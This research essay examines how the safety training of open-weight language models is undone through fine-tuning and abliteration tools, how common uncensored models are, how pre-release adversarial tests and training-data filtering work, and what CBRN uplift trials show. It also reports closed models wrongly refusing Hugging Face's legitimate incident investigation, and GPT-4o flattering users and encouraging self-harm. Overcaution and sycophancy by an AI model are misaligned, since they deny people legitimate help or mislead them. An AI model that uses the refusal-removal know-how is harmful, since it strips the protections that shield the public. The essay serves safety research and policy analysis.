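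### From GPT-4chan to Llama 2

In June 2022, two months before Stable Diffusion's release, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, on millions of posts from a 4chan board known for hateful and extremist content. He let the model post on that board without revealing that it was a bot, and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, which restricted and later disabled access to them.

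GPT-J had no refusal training for Kilcher to remove. He taught it a harmful way of writing, much as people later added faces and explicit content to Stable Diffusion. GPT-4chan is therefore an early case of harmful fine-tuning, but it isn't evidence of how well refusals survive such training.

Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, for approved researchers only. Within days somebody had put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, just as somebody had leaked Stable Diffusion's weights during its research release. The first LLaMA had few protections and would write a message pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta released Llama 2 openly in July, with chat versions trained to refuse some requests.

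By October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish had removed most of Llama 2-Chat's safety training for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). Their version of the largest model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two sets of test questions and did about as well as before on two tests of general ability. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimated that training this model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. That is at least 8,500 times the cost of undoing its safety training.

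Other researchers reached similar results in the same year. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues removed refusals with a small set of examples, and that Qi and colleagues found even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals. The second finding matches what Li and colleagues later reported for image models after concept erasure.

Zhan and colleagues also removed refusals from a closed model, using its provider's paid fine-tuning service. That provider could inspect customers' training data or stop offering the service, but Meta had no such control over downloaded copies of Llama 2.

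### Filters and licences for language models

Several companies now publish separate filter models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, alongside their open language models. These check text much as Stable Diffusion's safety filter checked pictures. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable, but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

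A bank that runs an open model for its customers has good reason to leave the safety filter on, but it may have to add one itself because many open models are released as files without a filter. Microsoft and NVIDIA warned companies in joint guidance that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

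The guidance also warns that a company may download a copy somebody has already altered. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file is identical to the one the developer published. This protects a company that wants the original model, but a missing signature will not deter people looking for a version without refusals.

Licence terms have become stricter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, found that licences allowing any use were losing download share, mainly to licences with an acceptable use policy. But these policies are no easier to enforce for language models than for image generators.

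People who publish under their own names are the most likely to obey a model's terms of use. A researcher made versions of Google's Gemma 2 without refusals for *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal, but withheld them because Google's terms forbid attempts to get around safety filters. Other people had already uploaded such versions to Hugging Face. Some licences, such as the common and permissive Apache 2.0, allow people to redistribute altered models, including those that no longer refuse.

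### Altered models on public sites

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 language models without their original safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The number of new ones grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had labeled only 16.5% of them as not for all audiences under its content policy.

In a later count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) found 3,471 original altered models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are smaller versions that run on ordinary computers. The originals and the copies mostly came from different people, and three accounts produced 52% of the copies.

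Deleting an original model leaves its copies available. One of the largest copying accounts, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, but other accounts had made the remaining 7,228. Some models are also on other sites, as were the celebrity models that Civitai banned.

Refusal removal became easier in late 2025, when a free tool automated it. People published about 89 new originals a month before then, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes tests by the Financial Times, whose reporters used the tool to remove refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without special hardware. The tool's maker told the newspaper that, by his own count, people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded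 13 million times.

Newer models do not seem much more resistant to abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares recent versions of Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral with their predecessors and finds that the newer versions are "not uniformly" harder to abliterate.

More altered models do not necessarily mean more users. 10a Labs also searched GitHub for programs that use such models and found that the number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of this growth came before the automated tool and coincided with the spread of software that lets people install a compressed model with one command, so easy installation may matter more than the number of models. The timing does not prove this, but the explanation fits the experience with ready-made adapters and websites for image models.

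10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 programs as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and malware. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Refusals also block some legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its servers in 2026, closed models misclassified its requests as an attempted attack and blocked them, so the company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

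### How far the image models served as a warning

Language-model developers could have learned a good deal from Stable Diffusion before Llama 2 was released. In October 2022, Rando and colleagues explained why Stable Diffusion's safety filter did not constrain users and recommended careful selection of training data instead. They also wanted every team that releases a popular model to have a formal security policy and a contact for people who find flaws.

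The clearest references to the experience with image generators come from policy debates. In June 2023, the month before Llama 2's release, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive with concerns about the leak of the first LLaMA, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They cited the use of Stable Diffusion to make violent images and pornographic deepfakes as evidence that open release makes abuse worse. They asked what risk assessments Meta had carried out and when it would consider a model unfit for public release.

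The senators carelessly wrote that such deepfakes feature women 96% of the time, but the headline of the article they cited gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. Their general point about Stable Diffusion does not depend on that number.

A few months after Llama 2's release, Seger and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's filter as their example of a safeguard that disappears when users run the model with different code, and referred readers to Rando and colleagues' study. They also recommended that developers consider how people might fine-tune a model before deciding to publish it. OpenAI did this for its own open release nearly two years later.

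The same influence is harder to find in developers' technical work. OpenAI's 2025 study of fine-tuning before release, described below, cites earlier experiments on language models, including those by Yang and by Qi, but none of the studies of Stable Diffusion's safeguards. By then, language-model researchers had their own evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals.

Some technical methods travelled in the opposite direction, from language models to image models, including LoRA and part of GIFT.

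Casper and colleagues explicitly connect altered image models used to create CSAM with the thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. But Casper also co-wrote the 2022 essay criticising Stable Diffusion's release and the study of video deepfakes, and Seger is another co-author of the 2026 paper. Some of the repeated references to image models come from the same few people, so they are weak evidence that the lesson had spread widely.

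The best-supported conclusion is that Stable Diffusion directly influenced arguments about whether to publish language models, but researchers seem to have rediscovered the technical problem independently. Its link to most developers' choices of safeguards is only an analogy. The policy warnings did not lead to restrictions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that a 2024 US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify limiting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them.

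### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then rolled back the update after outside testers found that it made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss, the open-weight language model it released in August 2025, which people now download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the changes malicious people could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss dangerous before publishing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without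 the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, while its general abilities remained intact. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They mainly compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk in both areas. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

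| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on several tests | Little or no gain |
| Compared with o3 on OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Worse |
| Compared with other open models | Level or slightly better | Not tested |

The published gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test that required long written answers about creating biological threats, because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the experts' level of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains in biology partly to the missing refusals and partly to new abilities. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test questions, and removing its refusals did not improve its scores.

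OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" in either area, and OpenAI released the original. Because the researchers had already removed the refusals, the decision depended on how little harm they thought the model could do without them. Stability AI could have run a similar test in August 2022 by switching off its filter and fine-tuning the model on sexual images before deciding whether to publish it.

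The test has several weaknesses. OpenAI judged its own product, although SecureBio, an outside non-profit, helped with some of the biology tests. SecureBio found the altered model about as capable as o3 on average. The training data was fairly small and the tools were simple, so a real attacker might get further. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models, which probably made those look less capable than they could become. Because the test covered only two kinds of severe harm, it does not show how useful gpt-oss would be for fraud or harassment.

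If developers compare each new model with existing open models, a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, may all look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend considering the absolute risk of a release as well as the increase over existing models.

### Whether other developers followed

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They examined the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten organisations, and of six image and video models commonly used for deepfakes. The table gives the number of models for which the developers mentioned each practice.

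| Practice | Language models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Making copies traceable | 0 | 0 |

The language-model developers mention data selection more often, but some mean selecting data for later safety training, and users can undo that training. The two groups look almost the same on the other practices. This survey also covers only what developers disclosed. For example, it counts Stable Diffusion as having no staged release, even though the model had a beta test and a research-only release.

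By 2026, testing models after fine-tuning had become an explicit recommendation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires such testing, but also that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A test with one kind of fine-tuning may miss what another kind would bring out.

Some developers have at least adopted the general approach. In the abstract of *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company that had recently published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, promised "robust safety testing" and staged releases. It also said it would choose the most open form of release that the evidence supported. These commitments are broader than a test like OpenAI's, and they do not show that adversarial fine-tuning has become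 normal practice.

Developers of newer models also can't rely on the gpt-oss result. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to CBS News, Moonshot has since released Kimi K3, which the company says outperforms some leading closed models at tasks such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. Removing the refusals from a model like that could expose abilities that gpt-oss never had.

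## Where language models differ from image models

Refusal training leaves a language model's dangerous knowledge in place, and a little fine-tuning makes it accessible again. A developer could instead remove that knowledge from the training data. Filtering the data gave open image models little lasting protection, as Creţu and colleagues found with pictures of children. It has protected language models better, at least in the largest of the experiments described here.

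### Keeping a subject out of a language model

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They wanted models that had learned ordinary biology but little that would help somebody make a biological weapon.

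Their filter worked in three steps:

1. A larger language model went through 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology and listed their specialised terms.
2. Software searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in, which was about 92% of the collection.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it scored as too close to the unwanted subject.

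The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much because they worried more about missing harmful documents than about losing harmless ones.

The researchers could not responsibly test for real weapons expertise, so they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on related but fairly harmless "proxy" knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. The researchers therefore excluded 405 questions that three other language models could all answer correctly without seeing the question.

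| Model | All questions | Without the guessable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Looser filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |

On the better questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing and the filtered ones scored 9 or 10 points above, so filtering removed about half of the margin over guessing. In a harder format, where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge did not fall noticeably.

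### What the fine-tuning test measured

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

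Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the other safeguards. This may be the most useful result for anyone adapting a model to an ordinary task. In image models that had unwanted content erased, harmless fine-tuning could restore it by accident.

Ten thousand fine-tuning steps is still not a large obstacle. All four runs took a total of about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a single run costs about $50 if suitable text is already available.

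Finding that text may be the harder part. The WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000 to create, and they contain only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting the dangerous material itself would take more money and expertise, but acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to its effect.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal handling of a chosen subject, prevented this, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right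 paper could also read it without the model, which is partly reassuring, though a novice may need the model to explain the paper.

The models had no training as chat assistants, and even the unfiltered one scored lower than other open models of similar size. It scored 43% on the better questions, for example, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that had learned more biology to begin with might also relearn the missing part faster.

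### Later experiments

Four studies from 2026 tested the same idea, and most of them found less resistance.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, which is harmless and easy to test, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing only the words and phrases was much more effective and did less damage to neighbouring subjects such as biology. The largest model trained this way was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

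Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a smaller advantage over later safeguards than it did in *Deep Ignorance*. They compared it with a leading "unlearning" method, which suppresses a subject in a finished model. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning, while undoing the removal of words and phrases took 13 times as many.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered medical documents. Their model of about one billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one, or roughly one token for every 200,000 in its original training. They then tried an addition to filtering. At regular intervals during the original training, they took a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Ordinary training changes the parameters θ to reduce the prediction error L, and these extra steps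 do the opposite:

- ordinary step, on permitted text: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)
- suppression step, on medical text: θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ)

Here ∇L points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, η is the step size, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The formulas omit details of the optimiser. With this addition, the same recovery took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, though that is still a tiny amount of text. The advantage over filtering alone was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may grow further in larger ones.

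Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. When they left viral proteins out of the training data, the models did worse on tasks involving those proteins and about as well on others. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, and larger models cost more to fine-tune.

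The fourth study, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), used the published *Deep Ignorance* models. The researchers report that rewriting a model's parameters in an equivalent form, which leaves its answers unchanged, can erase or even reverse the measured advantage of filtering. They argue that filtering may therefore add little or no resistance to tampering.

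Their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. They repeated each run three times and stopped after fewer than 300 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the original test. The filtered model caught up on the questions it was trained on, but on new questions it scored 54% against the unfiltered model's 60%, a gap that could be chance with so few runs. Their mathematical point is sounder. A model with no information about a subject can still learn it quickly, so a developer cannot infer from clean training data alone that relearning will be slow.

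### Comparing text with pictures

The table puts these results beside the experiment on pictures of children.

| Study | Removed from the training data | Test of recovery | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creţu and colleagues | Pictures of children | People judged whether pictures showed a child with glasses | Nearly full recovery in under an hour |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on sensitive biology | Exam questions | Resistance up to 305 million tokens |
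| Rathi and Radford | Medical documents | Predicting medical text | Recovery with 1.5 times the tokens that unlearning needed |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents | Predicting medical text | Recovery with 0.10 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, and the effects of mutations | Recovery for up to about $80 |

The studies define recovery differently, so the last column does not show that filtering works thousands of times better for biology than for medicine, or that text is safe and pictures are not. In the picture experiment, a user could try a dozen times for one recognisable result. In the biology exam, the model gets one attempt at each question and needs a particular fact to answer it.

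The two medical studies tested how well a model predicts medical articles, which is easier than the exam. A model gets better at this as soon as it picks up the articles' vocabulary and phrasing, even if it has learned few facts. This could explain much of the difference between 0.10 million and 305 million tokens, but nobody has run both tests on the same models. The models also differed in size, and the researchers filtered out and fine-tuned on different text.

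The studies also found opposite effects of model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more fine-tuning as a share of their original training, while Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less. None of the language models in these experiments had more than 6.9 billion parameters, so the developer of a model as large as the 405-billion-parameter one Meta has published would have to guess how long the protection lasts.

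### Why a visual concept may be easier to restore

The difference between pictures and technical text, if it is real, has several possible reasons. Researchers have measured parts of each, but none have directly compared language models with image models.

The most convincing explanation for the difference is the supply of replacement data. Anyone can collect ordinary photographs of children or of a particular woman, which are what a filtered image model lacks. Someone who wants to restore weapons knowledge needs specialised text and has to recognise which of it is correct. The high cost of the WMDP datasets supports this explanation. The protein study is also consistent with it, because the missing sequences were available from an existing database and recovery was cheap. It is still conjecture that scarce data would stop a capable group.

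Another explanation is that a visual concept needs few examples, while technical knowledge is spread over many documents. The first claim has some support. Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion needs a few hundred pictures to imitate a person or an artist's style, and personalisation methods need only a handful. The second claim is doubtful, because O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which would make it easier to filter out.

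Even a small subset may be hard to isolate, because a sensitive sentence can appear in a harmless document. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it learned some basic French because some of those documents quoted French sentences. Rathi and Radford cite this case as a reason for filtering words and phrases. Image filters have a similar problem when they miss pictures of children.

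A better version of the argument may be that learning the concept "child" is different from learning the thousands of separate facts in a branch of virology. An image model that has learned from some pictures what children look like can draw a child who was not in them, but training a language model on one virology paper does not teach it the results of the next. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

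Parts shared between the missing content and what a model has already learned may also matter. An image model trained only on adults has still learned faces, hands, skin and clothes, so fine-tuning has to change little. The biology models kept their general biology but did no better than chance in the harder exam format, which suggests that general biology did not supply the missing facts. But the Pokémon character that Creţu and colleagues used did not appear in prompted pictures either, and fine-tuning still taught it to the model easily. The more important comparison between text and pictures is how much shared parts speed up relearning, which remains conjecture.

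Finally, anyone who generates a dozen pictures can see at a glance which ones succeeded. But a novice with a dozen sets of technical instructions may not know which set is right, and testing each one could take weeks.

Errors also add up over a long procedure. Assume, with invented numbers, that a procedure has 20 steps, that a mistake in any step ruins it, and that mistakes are independent of each other:

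- 90% of steps correct: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of procedures work
- 60% of steps correct: 0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.004% of procedures work

A filter that made a language model moderately less reliable could therefore make it almost useless for a task with many steps, while the user of a moderately less reliable image model would need only a few more tries. The arithmetic holds if mistakes are independent, but real mistakes are not, and people can ask follow-up questions or notice when a step has failed. An exam score of 34% instead of 43% does not show how many procedures would fail.

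### Knowledge and behaviour

A model needs facts to provide weapons expertise, but it can write much other harmful text, such as insults, threats or a begging letter from an invented relative, using only ordinary language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can build durable safeguards against precise knowledge but not against this kind of behaviour.

Maini and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of training data. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suspected that a model must be able to recognise harmful behaviour before it can learn to avoid it.

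O'Brien and colleagues then tested two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. One was trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on 250 new ones. Another language model graded how far each answer complied and how useful it was. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better on average, and it was considerably more vulnerable to one type of prompt.

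This supports the distinction, but only weakly. The models were small, the researchers had not trained them, and the two experiments differed in other ways besides the type of content, including the filter and the amount of training data. O'Brien and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis.

Rathi and Radford offer a possible explanation. They taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical words refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. They think it had learned the easy task of separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words in an unpleasant arrangement, so a model can't rely on unfamiliar words to recognize it. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often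 as medical ones, so a developer's choice of filter also affects later safety training.

Making a sexual picture of a classmate requires no rare facts, only common pictures of bodies and a few of the classmate. The closest equivalents for language models are harassment, sexual text about real people and fraudulent messages, and filtering seems to protect poorly against those too. So part of the apparent difference between text and pictures may depend on whether the harmful output requires scarce technical knowledge or only common material.

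Filtering out sensitive biology is therefore worthwhile for developers of open language models, but it does not prevent most everyday misuse. GPT-4chan did not depend on secret knowledge, and neither do many of the fraud tools people have built on models without refusals.

### Documented harm and experimental evidence

AI-generated sexual images have identifiable victims, including hundreds of children, so the harm is clear even though researchers can dispute which models produced the images.

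Evidence on biological misuse comes from experiments that measure "uplift", meaning how much better volunteers do at a difficult task with a language model than without one. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an early study with models from the summer of 2023. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, but with only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

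Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a larger study by Amazon and the company Nemesys Insights. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most participants had a little relevant education, such as one college course, but were not experts. They wrote attack plans in one of three groups:

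- Group A planned with a search engine on the first day, then revised the plan with a language model on the second.
- Group B planned with a search engine on the first day and then stopped.
- Group C planned with a language model from the start.

Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers compared group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B to see whether the model helped people make a plan. They compared group A's first-day and second-day plans to see whether it helped people improve one.

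They confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. In other areas, some plans written with the model received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the overall comparison did not meet their standard for material uplift. In the second comparison, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of group A's improvement could have come from an extra day of work. Amazon also tested the model before release under controlled conditions, so the results do not describe what its customers could do.

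Writing a plan is easier than getting a result in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial by Hong and colleagues that tested laboratory work directly. They randomly assigned novices to use either language models or only the internet while attempting five harmless tasks that stand in for a virology procedure. The trial ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers registered their study plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. They found no significant difference between the groups on the main outcome.

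This is the best evidence of the three on whether novices can carry out the work, because it measured hands-on performance. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The trial may have missed a small benefit, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists or later models. The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

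Image abuse consists of many separate acts, so evidence of it accumulates quickly. A biological attack would be rare and could harm a great many people at once, and years without one would reveal little about its probability. Limited evidence of language model misuse therefore doesn't indicate a small danger in the way that a low count of ordinary crimes would. The comparison does justify more confidence that open image models have caused serious harm than that open language models will contribute to a much larger one, though they might.

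### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the right measure is marginal risk. A model that can explain how a disease spreads has not added much danger if a library book explains it equally well. They asked how much an open model increases a risk compared with closed models and with existing technology such as web search. Their framework has six parts:

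1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Under the framework, open models add different amounts of risk for the two kinds of harm. People could fake sexual pictures before 2022, but convincing ones took skill and time. Open image models and their adapters made them quick, cheap and private, and existing defences such as takedown requests have not kept up. The added risk is therefore large and well documented. For biology, the existing risk includes everything a search engine can find, and the laboratory trial found no clear benefit from a language model beyond that. On this evidence, an open model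 of the same ability would have added little risk for novices.

In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues raised the objection that the point of comparison moves. Suppose a developer accepts any release that increases a risk by less than 10% over the models already available, and each new model increases it by 5%. Every release passes, but after ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63. A fixed limit on the total risk would prevent this, but somebody would have to choose the limit and find a way to measure the risk.

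Critics can also object that if developers may publish until somebody demonstrates an added risk, the demonstration could come after an attack, when nobody can recall the weights. Defenders reply that the opposite rule would let anyone block a useful release by imagining a disaster. Neither rule works for every model. It seems reasonable to demand more evidence of safety before release when the possible harm is larger and harder to reverse, which means demanding more in biology than in most other fields.

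A comparison with closed models depends on how far ahead they are. O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates of six to twelve months. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson put the gap at about four months. A short gap can support either side, because an open model then looks like a small step beyond what people can already use, but it lacks the closed model's filters and account checks.

In 2025 Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4, a closed model, could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make such weapons, and it added stricter protections. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent. If the four-month gap applied to biology, open models without those protections would have reached that level before the end of 2025. The laboratory trial tested models from about the same period, and its result suggests that the precautions were conservative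 for novices. No comparable trial has covered 2026 models, so developers who publish weights today have to rely on results for weaker systems.
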